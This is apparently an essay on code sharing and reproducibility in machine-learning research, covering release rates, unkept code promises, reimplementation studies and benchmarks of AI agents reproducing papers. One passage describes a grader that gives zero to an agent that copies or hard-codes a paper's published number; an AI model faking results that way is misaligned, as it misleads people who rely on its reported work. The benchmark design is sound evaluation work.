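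None of the four counts has a category for RLHF. The topics can't be used to identify RLHF papers, because each paper gets only one topic and an RLHF paper could be assigned to any of those three. A paper that trains a chatbot with PPO might go under language models, while one that analyzes the PPO algorithm might go under reinforcement learning. Coakley and colleagues list a breakdown by subfield as future work.

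A useful count of RLHF papers with code would record separately whether each paper released the policy code, the preference data, the reward model and the reward model's training script. In a simple count, a paper that released only the policy code would be listed as having training code.

At all five conferences that Coakley and colleagues studied, 2024 papers written entirely by academics were more likely to document open code than papers with at least one industry author, though industry papers did better on several other items, such as how the data was split. If the same pattern holds within RLHF, papers with industry authors would be less likely to come with code. But the comparison covers whole conferences and shows only which group was ahead, not by how much, so it can't provide an estimate for RLHF.

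### Papers with code get more citations

Hicsonmez and colleagues found that, as of January 2026, papers with public code had on average more than twice as many citations as papers without it. They stress that this is a correlation, but hope the finding will encourage authors to share their code.

Releasing code probably causes some of the difference in citations. A researcher with a new method has to compare it with older ones, normally citing them, and it's much easier to run existing code than to reimplement a method. Hicsonmez et al. know colleagues who have decided never to compare their work with a paper that lacks code.

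But papers with and without code differ in other ways. Well-funded laboratories have more people to clean up and maintain a repository, and they might attract more citations even without releasing code. Authors may take more trouble over the code if they expect the paper to be important. A paper can also become popular first, and its authors then release the code because readers keep asking for it. A paper on a fashionable subject such as language models also has far more potential citers than one in a small field.

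The age of the papers probably has the opposite effect. Older papers have had longer to collect citations but are less likely to have code (39% of the 2021 papers had some, compared with 48% in 2024). If the comparison pools all years, the gap therefore looks smaller than it would between papers of the same year.

A more convincing study would compare papers from the same year, topic and research group. Better still, it could follow papers whose code came out long after publication and check whether they were then cited more often. Until someone does this, an author shouldn't expect uploading a repository to double a paper's citations.

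Authors don't seem to expect good code to bring them more citations, or at least not strongly enough to share it. Hicsonmez and colleagues point out that if citations were enough of a reward for good code, sharing would have become standard by now instead of leveling off.

They also considered measuring popularity by GitHub stars, which users give to repositories they like or want to follow, but decided against it. Some repositories that only introduce a paper have thousands of stars and no code.

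## Promised code: delays and releases that never come

Many papers published without code promise to release it later. Nobody appears to have measured the delay across machine-learning papers, and few people have checked how often authors keep their promises. The closest count is from a study of language-processing research, in which more than 30% of the papers had no public artifacts even though their authors had promised them. The best evidence on what happens when readers ask for missing code is older and comes from research on computer systems such as databases, compilers and security tools.

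### Asking authors for their code

In 2012, Collberg and Proebsting read a security paper and thought they could defeat the analyses it described, as they recount in *Repeatability in Computer Systems Research* (2016). They asked the authors for the prototype and got no answer, so they tried to reimplement it. The paper had an undefined variable, an unused function, and a formula that mixed incompatible types. When they asked for clarification, one author replied, "I unfortunately have few recollections of the work".

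They then requested the source code from the authors' university under a state open-records law. The university's lawyers couldn't find a confirmed copy. When they requested the authors' emails, they received a bill for $2,263.66, which they declined to pay. Finally, they asked the National Science Foundation for the grant proposals behind the research. In one of them, the lead researcher had promised to share data and software with the research community "when appropriate".

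Collberg and Proebsting then tried systematically to obtain the code behind published papers. Their research assistants took 601 papers from eight conferences and five journals, mostly from 2012, and set aside those that needed special hardware or didn't rest on code. They looked for the remaining papers' code in the papers themselves, on the authors' websites and in public repositories. If that failed, they emailed every author whose address they could find and sent reminders to those who didn't reply. They limited themselves to one request per author, which excluded some more papers and left 402, according to the technical report by Collberg, Proebsting and Warren (2015), *Repeatability and Benefaction in Computer Systems Research*.

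The team recorded code as unavailable if the authors sent only part of it or only a compiled program, or if they asked for a signed license or confidentiality agreement, or for credit in any follow-up work. Code also counted as unavailable if the authors wrote that they would "send code soon" and then stopped replying, or if it arrived more than two months after the first email. The unavailable category therefore includes code that authors sent late because they were tidying it up, along with code they refused to share.

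Once the researchers had the code, an assistant got 30 minutes to build it, which means turning the source code into a program that can run. If that didn't work, a second assistant could take as long as necessary. The researchers didn't check whether the program gave the published results.

| Outcome | Share of the 402 papers | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Obtained and built within 30 minutes | 32.3% | 130 |
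| Obtained and built, with no time limit | 48.3% | 194 |
| Built, or the authors said it would build with reasonable effort | 54.0% | 217 |

The remaining 46% includes papers whose authors withheld their code, didn't reply or replied too late, as well as papers whose code wouldn't build. The 54.0% depends on a survey that 59.5% of authors answered. According to the list of categories on the University of Arizona's *Repeatability in Computer Science* website, a paper counted as a failure if the team couldn't build its code and the author didn't answer the survey, so some of the code counted as failing may have been fine.

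The survey also asked authors whether their published code was the version that produced the paper's results. Of the 177 who answered, 83.1% said it was, 12.4% said it wasn't but they could supply the right version, and 4.5% said they could no longer supply it. One author wasn't sure he had the final version but thought it "should be at least 99% close". In RLHF, a small change in how the code scales rewards can matter, so code that close may still not reproduce the results.

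These papers are over a decade old, and their authors were answering private emails. Researchers who promise code in a published paper may feel more pressure to deliver it, but the grant proposal shows that a written promise with no date can mean very little.

### Promises in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have long shared code less often than they say they are willing to. Collberg and Proebsting cite a 2010 survey by Stodden of people registered for NeurIPS, in which 74% said they were willing to share code after publication, but only 30% had put some of their code on their own websites. Some of the others may have shared code elsewhere, and those who said they were willing to share had not necessarily promised to.

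In *Shoulders of Giants*, Ranathunga, de Silva and colleagues (2024) searched a sample of 355 language-processing papers from 2015 to 2023 for words such as "release" and "github". They read the surrounding paragraphs to see whether the authors promised a new artifact and linked to it. At LREC, a conference on language resources, 36% of the papers that promised data gave no link.

The researchers also sampled 430 papers from 2020 to 2023 whose authors had promised data, code, a language model or a tool, and followed all the links. They counted a promise as broken if there was no link, the link was dead, or the promised artifact wasn't there. Promises of code were kept most often, and most code links worked. Promises of data were broken more often. The overall rate of broken promises, more than 30%, covers every kind of artifact, so the rate for code alone is probably lower.

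The sampling also suggests that 30% is too high for the field as a whole. Ranathunga and colleagues sorted languages into six classes by how much data exists for them, and sampled roughly equal numbers of papers from each. Languages with almost no data therefore carry about as much weight as English, and promised data was hardest to find for those languages. The team also clicked each link only once and would have missed links added in later versions of a paper. On the other hand, they accepted a repository as soon as they saw suitable files in it, so partial and broken code passed.

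Authors also make promises when replying to reviewers. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI tools for research, cites an audit of ICLR 2025 that found an average of 11.8 such promises per paper. About a quarter, or three per paper, were unfulfilled in the camera-ready version, and experiments were among the most common of these. The figures cover every type of promise, so they don't give a rate for code. Many authors also plan to open their repository only after the camera-ready version, which makes it an early point to check for code.

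### Placeholder repositories

A placeholder repository can also be a promise of code. Hicsonmez and colleagues report that it's easy to find pages from their five conferences that have read "code coming soon" for at least a year.

An anonymous, automated audit tried to count the NeurIPS 2024 papers whose promised code never appeared. On February 3, 2026, more than a year after the conference, it listed 98 empty or false repositories and 2,404 real ones, so 3.9% of the 2,502 papers with a GitHub link had an empty or false repository. The audit deserves little weight. Its list includes links to unrelated third-party projects, whose owners had promised the papers' readers nothing. It also misses any promise made without a link, and 1,533 papers had no GitHub link. Its creator built the program in one night with AI-written code and warns that it produces both false positives and false negatives.

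The repository count by Hicsonmez and colleagues gives a much larger number for the same conference. They downloaded 2,621 repositories for NeurIPS 2024 papers and found training or test code in 2,056, which leaves 565, or 22%, with neither. As in the ICLR count, some of those may be datasets or wrong links. The number of placeholders is most likely between 98 and 565, but neither figure is a firm limit.

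Medical researchers who build prediction models share code much less often, but when they do, the repository almost always contains some. Sounack, Giancotti and colleagues (2026) found in *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* that only 12.2% of 3,967 articles shared code. Of the 447 repository links in those articles, 38 didn't work, typically because the repository was private or the address was malformed. Only two of the repositories they could open had no source code, though their test was easier to pass, since a single non-empty code file was enough. One possible explanation for the difference is that machine-learning authors gain more from announcing code early, because reviewers and readers in their field expect it.

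A repository with a very short README isn't necessarily a placeholder. Zhang (2019), in *An Explorative Study of GitHub Repositories of AI Papers*, downloaded 1,798 repositories and found that 12% had fewer than five lines of README, but some of those could have held good code with no explanation. Zhang also watched the links for a month, during which several repositories disappeared. Released code can be withdrawn, so a paper that passes an audit may fail the same audit a month later.

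### Why the date of an audit matters

The share of promises that authors have kept depends heavily on when somebody checks. Suppose that the share of papers with code t months after a conference is

0.8(1 − 2^(−t/4))

In this example, 80% of authors eventually release their code. Half of those do so within four months, half of the rest within the next four, and so on. An auditor would find code for 0.8 × (1 − 0.841), or about 13% of papers, after one month and 0.8 × (1 − 0.125), or 70%, after twelve. If the auditor checked this year's conference after one month and last year's on the same day, this year's release rate would look much lower even though authors' behavior had not changed.

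Even a late audit counts some delayed releases as broken promises. In the example, 73% of the papers have code after 14 months, about as long as the anonymous audit waited. Another 7% will release it later, which is a quarter of the papers still without code at that point.

This problem affects the apparent drop in code sharing in 2025. Hicsonmez and colleagues collected their citation data on January 18, 2026, but don't say when they downloaded the repositories. If they did both at about the same time, the NeurIPS 2025 papers were only about six weeks past their conference, while the 2024 papers had had an extra year for their code to appear.

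Real authors are faster than those in the example, because many publish their code before the conference. A more realistic guess is that 39% of papers have code when the conference opens and another 14% get it later, again with half of the remaining late releases arriving every four months. An audit after six weeks would then find code for 42% of papers, and an audit a year later would find it for 52%. If the likely error in the 2025 table is corrected, the NeurIPS share fell from 50.9% to 41.7%, so delay alone could explain the whole drop. This doesn't prove that it did, because I chose numbers that fit, and nobody has measured how the share of papers with code actually grows after a conference.

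The failed downloads at NeurIPS may also reflect delayed releases. Hicsonmez and colleagues couldn't download 25% of the suspected code links in the 2024 papers and 41% in the 2025 papers, while the rate at the other four conferences changed by less than two percentage points. GitHub shows outsiders the same error page for a private repository as for one that doesn't exist, so some of the 2025 failures may be repositories that the authors hadn't yet made public. But the language model also picked out a code link in 96% of the 2025 papers, up from 86% the year before, and some of the extra links were probably wrong.

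Release lag is hard to reconstruct. A repository's history shows when the code changed, but not when the repository became public, and authors can work in private for months before they open it. To measure the lag, researchers would have to check the same links regularly from the day each paper came out. To compare years, they would only need to check each conference's papers the same length of time after the conference.

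### Code that arrives after somebody asks

In *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection*, Duan (2025) looked at seven papers on detecting AI-generated images. Five came with tools that a reader could use directly, one had only training code, and one had no code. Users asked whether the missing code would be released, but the authors didn't answer. Some of the other papers had started with partial code, which their authors completed after users asked about it. Duan concludes that anyone who surveys code availability has to state the date.

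A recent experiment suggests that asking authors to fix their code can work well. In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026), an AI agent examined the code that came with papers, and ten author teams received GitHub issues, which are public reports of problems with a repository. All ten teams said they had updated their code. One admitted that several scripts it had marked as available on the checklist were missing from its submission. After reviewing the replies and the new files, the agent recommended closing 15 of the 20 issues, and it ran the code successfully for nine of those 15.

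Ten teams is a small sample, and authors may take a complaint from a conference audit more seriously than one from a stranger. Ordinary users often wait a long time for a reply. Alrashedy and Binjahlan (2023), in *How do Software Engineering Researchers Use GitHub?*, studied 309 repositories from software-engineering papers. The first issue in a repository was most often about installation (36.4%) or a bug such as a missing file (28.3%). In the 47 repositories whose owner had answered at least one issue, owners answered 41% of issues, after 23 days on average. The true response rate is uncertain because authors often reply from personal accounts, and the study didn't count those replies as the owner's.

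Only about a third of the repositories had received any issue or proposed change. If authors complete their code only when someone asks, the code for an obscure paper may never be completed. The first people to try a new RLHF method may also use a different version of the repository from the one readers find a year later.

### Why authors withhold or delay code

The most common excuse is that the code isn't ready. In Stodden's survey, the time needed to clean up and document code was among the main reasons for not sharing it, along with having to answer users' questions. Hicsonmez and colleagues object that if the code is a mess, the results may be too, and that AI coding assistants can now do much of the tidying. They concede that most of the work is making sure other people can install the code and reproduce the published results, which an assistant can't simply do for them.

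Collberg and Proebsting point out that reworked code may help people build on the research, but it doesn't let them verify the published results, because those came from the old version. Authors could upload the messy code on the day of publication and improve it later. The burden of answering questions is a more serious concern. One researcher told them his group had stopped sharing its system because helping outsiders took more time than the group's own research. But authors can release code and state that they offer no support.

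Sometimes a student leaves and nobody else knows how to run their code. One research group had a prototype with many parts that only a former student could operate. Another author lost everything when three disks failed at once. A group that keeps its code in a shared repository from the beginning at least avoids that kind of loss. Hicsonmez and colleagues reply that preparing the code should be part of the developer's job, even for an intern who will leave after a few months. This is good advice for the head of a laboratory, but it doesn't help a reader once the student has left.

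Researchers at companies often need permission to release anything. "Your best bet is to reimplement", one of them told Collberg and Proebsting. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) reports that 69 of 94 NeurIPS papers presenting new models had public code. The odds of release for a paper written entirely by industry authors were about 22% of the odds for a purely academic paper from the same year. At that ratio, if 80% of academic papers had code, about 47% of industry papers would.

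The gap is smaller in computer graphics, where 31.3% of papers with industry involvement came with source code or a compiled program, compared with 45.4% of purely academic papers, according to *Code Replicability in Computer Graphics* (2020). Neither comparison shows that company approval is the cause, since industry papers may also differ in subject or depend more on private data.

Hicsonmez and colleagues argue that a company that withholds its code either gains only a little time, because competitors can reimplement the method from the paper, or publishes a paper with too little detail to have much scientific value. This argument is a bit too simple, since a few months' lead can be worth a lot in a fast-moving field, and a paper can contain a useful idea even if nobody outside the company can reproduce its exact score. They also mention a common compromise, in which the company releases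 the weights and inference code, possibly under a restrictive license.

Other authors don't own everything they used. One system that Collberg and Proebsting asked for belonged partly to three universities, and another ran on top of a commercial product. Training data can have similar restrictions or contain private information. Authors may then have a good reason to withhold the data, but they can usually still publish their own code, with instructions for obtaining the data or a small artificial sample in the same format. Medical researchers have strong reasons to protect their data, yet Sounack and colleagues found data or a sample dataset in 37.1% of the repositories they examined. An RLHF group with confidential preference labels could release its reward-model training script with a few invented comparisons.

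Academics worry about being copied too. Respondents to Stodden's survey feared that others would use their code without citing it or that competitors would gain an advantage. Stodden proposed a license that would require attribution, but it wouldn't stop a rival from publishing the obvious next paper first. A group working on a follow-up paper therefore has an incentive to delay releasing its code, though it could at least give a release date instead of writing "coming soon".

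"Misuse" can mean unfair comparisons with other methods or harm to the public. One author, after a bad experience with an earlier comparison, wanted to know in advance if anyone planned to use the code in another. Public code with clear instructions is a better protection against unfair comparisons, because without it rivals have to write their own version and may do it badly. In a case involving public harm, a security researcher couldn't release code because of an agreement with a company and the privacy risks to ordinary people. Constraints like these can be a good reason never to publish the code, or to share it only with people who have signed an agreement, but then the authors shouldn't promise a public release in the paper.

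Collberg and Proebsting don't think it's realistic to demand code from everyone. They propose that each paper include a "sharing contract", which reviewers would see at submission and readers in the published version. Authors would list what they will share, whether it's free, whether it comes as source code, and how long they will provide support. In the contract for their own study, they offered free source code and data indefinitely, with installation help and bug fixes until the end of 2016. They also want funding agencies to pay for programmers who maintain research code, and to audit randomly selected grants to check whether researchers shared what they had promised.

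The contract would make it much harder to avoid a commitment by using a vague phrase like "when appropriate". The proposed format includes a date after which the code might no longer be available, but no release deadline, which would be more useful for machine-learning papers.

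## Attempts to reproduce published results, by people and by AI agents

Missing code matters less when other researchers can reproduce the results without it. In the largest study of reimplementation, one researcher reproduced 162 of 255 papers without using the authors' code. Teams using the authors' code reproduced six of seven papers in one study and two of eight in another, so the evidence on re-runs is thin and rather contradictory. AI agents do much worse when they have to write the code themselves, although they are already good at finding problems in released code.

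### Reimplementing 255 papers without the code

Edward Raff spent eight years writing machine-learning algorithms from scratch for his software library, JSAT. In *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, published in The Gradient, he describes a study based on his notes. He took every paper he had tried to implement up to 2017 and excluded those where he had looked at released code or knew the authors personally. He had reproduced 63.5% of the remaining 255 papers.

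Raff recorded 26 features of each paper and tested which were associated with successful reproduction. Papers that stated their hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, were reproduced more often. So were papers that were easy to read and papers with fewer equations per page, probably because the most readable papers use equations sparingly. Papers with detailed pseudocode were reproduced no more often than papers with none, and those with terse lists of steps that referred to other parts of the paper were reproduced less often. Simplified example problems made no difference either, which Raff found hard to explain. He tested the features one at a time, and with 26 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about one would look important by chance.

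He also emailed questions about 50 papers to their authors. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied (85%) and 1 of the other 24 (4%). The replies may have supplied details missing from the papers, but authors who remember a project well enough to answer questions about it may also have written it up more carefully.

Raff's 84% reproduction rate covers only papers whose authors replied to him. He contacted authors about 50 papers and reproduced 23 of them, or 46%. This is lower than his overall rate of 63.5%, presumably because he wrote mostly about papers that were giving him trouble. Gundersen and colleagues are therefore not quite right to describe the result as an increase from 63.5% to 84% after Raff contacted the authors.

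Raff tried to reproduce papers without using their released code, and the existence of that code was at best a weak sign that he would succeed. This suggests that authors who release code don't write noticeably more complete papers. It doesn't show how much the code would have helped him.

Raff regards his 63.5% success rate as a lower bound, since specialists might succeed where he failed. He couldn't reproduce any of the Bayesian or fairness papers he tried, but he doesn't conclude that those fields are irreproducible. Gundersen and colleagues think the rate is too high to represent machine learning as a whole, because Raff chose papers that suited his library and got better with practice. Both could be right, since a team of specialists might exceed his rate and a student attempting one unfamiliar paper would probably do worse.

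### Thirty famous papers, with and without code

Gundersen and colleagues took the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. They rejected eight of the 30 because these needed new data or special hardware. For the other 22, they used the authors' code if they could find it and otherwise wrote their own. They spent at most 40 hours on each paper and didn't contact the authors.

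| What the team could find | Papers attempted | Success | Partial success | Failure | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Counting partial successes, the team reproduced 6 of the 7 papers with code and data (86%) and 5 of the 15 with data only (33%). Both samples are very small, so the 95% confidence intervals, roughly the range of true rates that fit each result, are wide. They run from about 49% to 97% for the first group and from 15% to 58% for the second.

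The difference is unlikely to be luck, even though the intervals overlap. The team succeeded in 11 of 22 attempts. If code made no difference, at least six of the seven papers with code would be among those 11 only about 3% of the time. Counting only full successes, the team reproduced 5 of the 7 papers with code and 1 of the 15 without, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time.

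Gundersen and colleagues define an experiment as one method run on one dataset, and call a paper a success if every experiment they completed agreed with the original. This standard is generous, since one paper met it after they completed only one of its ten experiments. A paper was a partial success if at least one experiment agreed and at least one didn't. The team completed all the experiments for only three papers, none of which came with code.

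Only one paper with code failed to reproduce. Its working code let the team complete about 24 of its 31 experiments in just ten hours, and none of them agreed with the published results.

Gundersen and colleagues recorded 20 kinds of problem and checked which were associated with failed reproductions. Data problems stood out. They could not reproduce any of the five papers where the dataset they found online didn't match the description, or any of the four that didn't explain the split between training and test data. Poorly documented or partly missing code seemed not to matter, and they conclude that sharing some code is sufficient.

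That conclusion is too strong. Readers can only notice badly documented code if the code was released, so these problems turned up mostly in papers with code, and the team reproduced nearly all of those. Testing whether good documentation helps would require comparing well-documented code with badly documented code, and seven papers are too few for that. The team also fitted a statistical model with 20 problem types to just 22 papers and had no separate papers to test it on, so its 91% accuracy is very weak evidence of how well it would work on other papers.

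### From 22 papers to an estimate for the whole field

These few cases are the basis for a much larger claim. Coakley and colleagues estimate that the share of reproducible papers at five big AI conferences rose from 28% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. They didn't try to reproduce any of the papers. They multiplied the proportions of papers with code and data by the success rates from the study of famous papers:

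estimated rate = 0.86 × (share with code and data) + 0.33 × (share with open data only)

In 2024, 64% of empirical papers had both open code and open data, and 27% had only open data. If 86% of the first group and 33% of the second can be reproduced, the estimated share of reproducible empirical papers is also 64% (0.86 × 64% + 0.33 × 27%). In 2014, the two groups made up 11% and 57% of empirical papers, which gives an estimate of 28% at the same reproduction rates.

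One more failure among the seven papers with code would have lowered the 2024 estimate by nine points. Other plausible success rates change the results even more:

| Assumed success rates (code and data / data only) | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 86% / 33%, as published | 28% | 64% |
| 49% / 15%, the lower ends of the intervals | 14% | 35% |
| 97% / 58%, the upper ends of the intervals | 44% | 78% |
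| 71% / 7%, counting full successes only | 12% | 48% |

The estimate still rises under all of these changes because the method more or less guarantees it. If a is the success rate for papers with code and data, and b is the rate for papers with data only, the estimate changes by 0.53a − 0.30b, because the first group's share of papers grew by 53 points and the second's shrank by 30. This is positive unless papers with only data are at least 1.8 times as reproducible as papers with both, which is implausible. The estimate therefore reflects the growth in sharing, and can't show whether papers became easier or harder to reproduce for any other reason, such as the growing cost of training.

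Coakley and colleagues say that they exclude papers with private data because their reproducibility is unknown, but the formula includes these papers in the total and counts their success rate as zero. Excluding them would raise the estimates to about 42% for 2014 and 70% for 2024, and would shrink the increase from 36 points to about 29.

Applying the results from those seven papers to the average conference paper is also a big extrapolation. One of the seven introduced XGBoost, a widely used machine-learning library whose users have had ample opportunity to find the bugs. Gundersen and colleagues had also found the code, whereas Coakley and colleagues accept a statement that code is available. Coakley and colleagues call their estimate highly uncertain and say they know of no better data for it. That's fair, but readers who see "64%" quoted on its own are unlikely to guess that it depends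 on 22 papers.

### When released code doesn't run

Arvan, Pina and Parde (2022), in *Reproducibility in Computational Linguistics*, randomly selected eight papers with code from EMNLP 2021, a large language-processing conference, and tried to re-run them. They succeeded with two, a success rate of 25% (95% confidence interval about 7% to 59%).

Arvan and colleagues used a low standard for success, counting any attempt that produced results at all. For one of the two successes, the paper reported a score of 33.2 for one of its models, and the re-run gave 5.8. That experiment used only 16 training examples, so the scores depend heavily on chance. For the other, they could run only one pass through the training data instead of the recommended 200, but still got 87.7% accuracy compared with the published 90.5%.

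The six failures had quite ordinary causes:

- One program had syntax errors. After the team fixed them, it ran for about an hour and crashed.
- Two repositories didn't explain which files or functions produced which results.
- One paper needed a file of word representations that was no longer online.
- One program mixed up data on the processor and data on the graphics card.
- One relied on a scoring tool that the team couldn't install, and the link to its instructions was dead.

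The team contacted the authors about all six failed repositories. Two replied, and one supplied a fix, but too late for the team to test. Four of the six repositories would have done well on a checklist, since they had instructions, a list of dependencies and scripts for training or evaluation.

Arvan and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Wieling and colleagues, who used the released code and data of ten language-processing papers and came close to the published results for six. The results of these studies probably differ largely because of effort and paper selection. Gundersen and colleagues worked on famous papers for up to 40 hours each and wrote missing parts themselves. Arvan and colleagues had a smaller budget and considered rewriting the code outside the scope of their study. Replacing the 86% in the formula above with their 25% would lower the estimate for 2024 from 64% to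 25%. The lower estimate isn't better, since the 25% comes from eight papers and a different definition of success, but the gap shows how little is known about the success rate of re-runs.

Arvan and colleagues recommend that authors release the whole software environment in a container, a package that includes the right version of every tool. This would have prevented the problems with missing files and defunct tools. They also recommend including a script for each result and a small experiment that runs in minutes, as one of the two successful papers did.

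### How to score an AI agent's reimplementation

Reproducing a paper's results takes people a long time, so researchers have begun to give the job to AI agents, which are language models that can write files, run programs and react to the output. The best-known test of reimplementation is PaperBench (Starace et al., 2025). It requires an agent to replicate 20 papers from ICML 2024 from scratch, without the authors' code, according to *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding et al., 2026).

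PaperBench grades each replication against a hierarchical rubric, not only on whether the agent got the published number. Its creators worked with each paper's authors to write the rubric, which breaks the replication down into smaller and smaller requirements. A language model judges the individual requirements. Its F1 score against human graders is 0.83, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

*PAPERBENCHX* (2026), a benchmark from the company UniPat AI, applies a similar idea mostly to other sciences, such as chemistry and photonics, and gives the arithmetic for its own score:

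R = Σ wᵢsᵢ

Here sᵢ is the score for requirement i, between 0 and 1, and wᵢ is its weight. The weights add up to 1. Suppose building the model has a weight of 0.4, running the experiment 0.3 and confirming the paper's claim 0.3. An agent that does the first two perfectly but fails to confirm the claim scores 0.7.

Ten agent set-ups, including one with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, attempted the 93 tasks in *PAPERBENCHX*. The highest average score was 59%, but the strongest set-up fully reproduced only 13 tasks (14%), where full reproduction meant scoring above 90%. None of the ten fully reproduced any of another 71 tasks. The scores include partial credit, which is useful for comparing agents that all fail, but a reader could easily mistake a score of 59% for a 59% chance of reproducing a paper. These results are weak evidence about machine-learning papers, because most of the tasks depend on specialized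 scientific software.

### Agents with and without the authors' code

Salunkhe and colleagues designed a benchmark to measure how much released artifacts help an agent reproduce results. They selected 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and chose one result from each, usually from the experiment that needed the least compute among those supporting the main claim. The agent received the paper, any released artifacts and up to 96 hours on an H100 graphics processor. It had to run the experiment itself and match the chosen result within a fixed tolerance.

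| What the authors released | Papers | Reproduced by DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 34 | 14 (41%) |
| Code and data, but no weights | 33 | 9 (27%) |
| No code | 33 | 4 (12%) |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the strongest of four agents overall. Muse Spark 1.2 did slightly better on papers without code, reproducing 15% of them. The benchmark has equal numbers of each kind of paper, but papers without code are less common at NeurIPS. Weighting DeepSeek-V4-Flash's three reproduction rates by the proportions that Salunkhe and colleagues found at NeurIPS gives an overall rate of about 30%.

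Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, graded the attempts. It checked each agent's report by tracing every number back to the run that produced it. An agent that copied the published number or wrote it into the program got zero. Three people also graded the attempts without seeing the model's scores, and their grades agreed well with the model's (F1 of 0.82).

Success fell with each missing artifact, but that doesn't prove that the missing artifacts caused all of the drop. Authors decide what to release, and those who release nothing may also write vaguer papers or study harder problems. A cleaner experiment would take papers with code and hide the code from half of the agents. Even then, an agent might remember the code from training, which is a concern for any benchmark that withholds public code. Salunkhe and colleagues note that this risk is lower for papers whose authors never released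 code.

Most of the failures had little to do with a lack of computing power. Failed attempts used only 29% of their budget on average. In the 48 attempts with the largest budgets, the agents used about 6% of them and reproduced one result. The most common mistake, in 63 of the 400 attempts, was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Future agents may well learn to test the pieces first, as a patient human programmer would. Salunkhe and colleagues ran each agent only once per paper. They also tested none of the most capable models of 2026, so the rates are probably already out of date as a measure of what AI can do.

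Agents do far better when somebody has already confirmed that the code works. CORE-Bench, an older benchmark, has them re-run the code of papers known to be reproducible, and Salunkhe and colleagues say recent models have practically solved it. The 41% figure is more relevant to someone opening an arbitrary repository, because nobody had checked beforehand that those results could be reproduced.

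### Finding problems without running the code

An agent can also help by reading a repository and predicting where a user will get stuck. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,149 papers from NeurIPS 2022, NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2026. It used 7,553 problems that users had reported on GitHub, rather than a list of faults written by experts.

They first collected the papers' repositories and had a language model pick out the user reports about reproducibility. They used the current version of the code for open reports and the version from just before the report for closed ones, so the agent saw the code as the user had. They also removed the commit history and cut off internet access, because either would have revealed the answers.

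The agent then read the paper and the code but wasn't allowed to run anything. It listed the problems a user would probably meet, with the likeliest first, and only the first ten counted. A second language model, GPT-5.5, compared this list with the hidden user reports. It labeled a report an exact match if the agent had found essentially the same problem with the same trigger, and a semantic match if the agent had found a related problem, such as a different missing file from the same set. The results for ICLR 2026 were:

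| Model | Reports matched exactly | Reports matched exactly or semantically | Papers with at least one match of either kind | Papers with every report matched | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25.4% | 58.1% | 89.7% | 65.6% | $1.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.7% | 54.1% | 86.5% | 57.1% | $4.07 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.3% | 53.1% | 89.0% | 55.3% | $0.29 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 13.4% | 43.4% | 82.1% | 52.0% | $0.22 |

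The 89.7% figure is the most lenient measure in the study, because the agent had ten tries to come near any one of a paper's reports, and the ICLR papers averaged 3.6 reports each. Papers in the 2022 NeurIPS datasets track had almost ten reports each, and GPT-5.5 came near at least one for 96.6% of those papers, even though it matched a smaller share of the individual reports (51.0%) than at ICLR. The 25.4% figure is more relevant to authors who want to know exactly what is broken in their paper.

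Li and colleagues kept only papers with at least one reported reproducibility problem. At ICLR 2026, that was 280 of 5,355 accepted papers, or about 5%. The 89.7% therefore doesn't mean nine in ten ICLR papers have problems, or that an agent can tell a good repository from a bad one. The selection leaves out papers whose code nobody has tried. It also leaves out the most heavily discussed repositories, because Li and colleagues excluded any with more than 100 issues.

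The agent also produced 18 findings on three repositories without any reports. In a manual check, 14 were supported, three were judged exaggerated and one was rejected. This is encouraging, but three repositories are a small sample.

Li and colleagues report a false-positive rate of at most 3.5%. They measured it by giving the agent code in which the authors had already fixed a reported problem and checking whether the agent still reported that problem. This is a sensible test for one kind of false alarm, but it doesn't mean that 96.5% of an agent's findings are correct, because the agent could report other problems that don't exist and still pass.

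Better evidence comes from 89 ICLR papers that each had a single user report, where the agent's top finding didn't match that report. Li and colleagues checked those findings by hand and found concrete evidence of a plausible problem in every case. Users often report only the first problem that stops them, so many real problems are never reported on GitHub.

GPT-5.5 was both the judge and the best-performing model. Li and colleagues had a person check 150 of its decisions, and the two agreed on whether there was a match in 128 cases (85%). The person rejected 16 of the 100 matches and found a match in 6 of the 50 cases GPT-5.5 had marked as non-matches. If those error rates hold generally, the true figure for exact or semantic matches at ICLR is about 54% instead of 58.1%. But all 150 cases came from GPT-5.5's own findings, so the check can't show whether it judged them more leniently than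 those of other models.

Li and colleagues sort the reported problems into four groups: code that crashes immediately, crashes later, uses the wrong setup or finishes with the wrong numbers. They call the last two silent because the program can run without an error message. Wrong setups were the largest group at every conference, with 52% to 59% of reports. Typical examples are a configuration that differs from the paper's, or missing or incorrect trained weights.

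Agents were best at finding wrong setups, which often leave traces in the README, the configuration files or the paper. They were worse at predicting late crashes and wrong numbers, which may only show up after hours of training. An error in reward scaling could easily lead to wrong numbers rather than a crash, since training would finish normally but produce a somewhat worse model.

Most of the agent's success came from the code. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 matched 57.0% of ICLR reports exactly or semantically, compared with 58.1% when it also had the paper. The paper made more difference to exact matches, which rose from 20.9% to 25.4%. A check like this costs about a dollar per paper, so a conference could afford to run it on every repository and send the results to the authors.

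### Is official code still necessary if an agent can write it?

Some systems now turn a paper directly into a code repository. One is Paper2Code, whose creators ran the count of GitHub links in abstracts. Li and colleagues report that its evaluation covered 90 papers, with experts assessing the results. If such systems become good enough, authors might reasonably question whether to spend weeks cleaning up their own code.

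They may be right for many purposes. Someone who wants to try a method on new data needs a working version, which may not have to match the original in every detail. An agent's version could even be tidier and easier to install. Raff's results show that a skilled person can reproduce many papers from the text alone, and there's no obvious reason an agent couldn't eventually match him.

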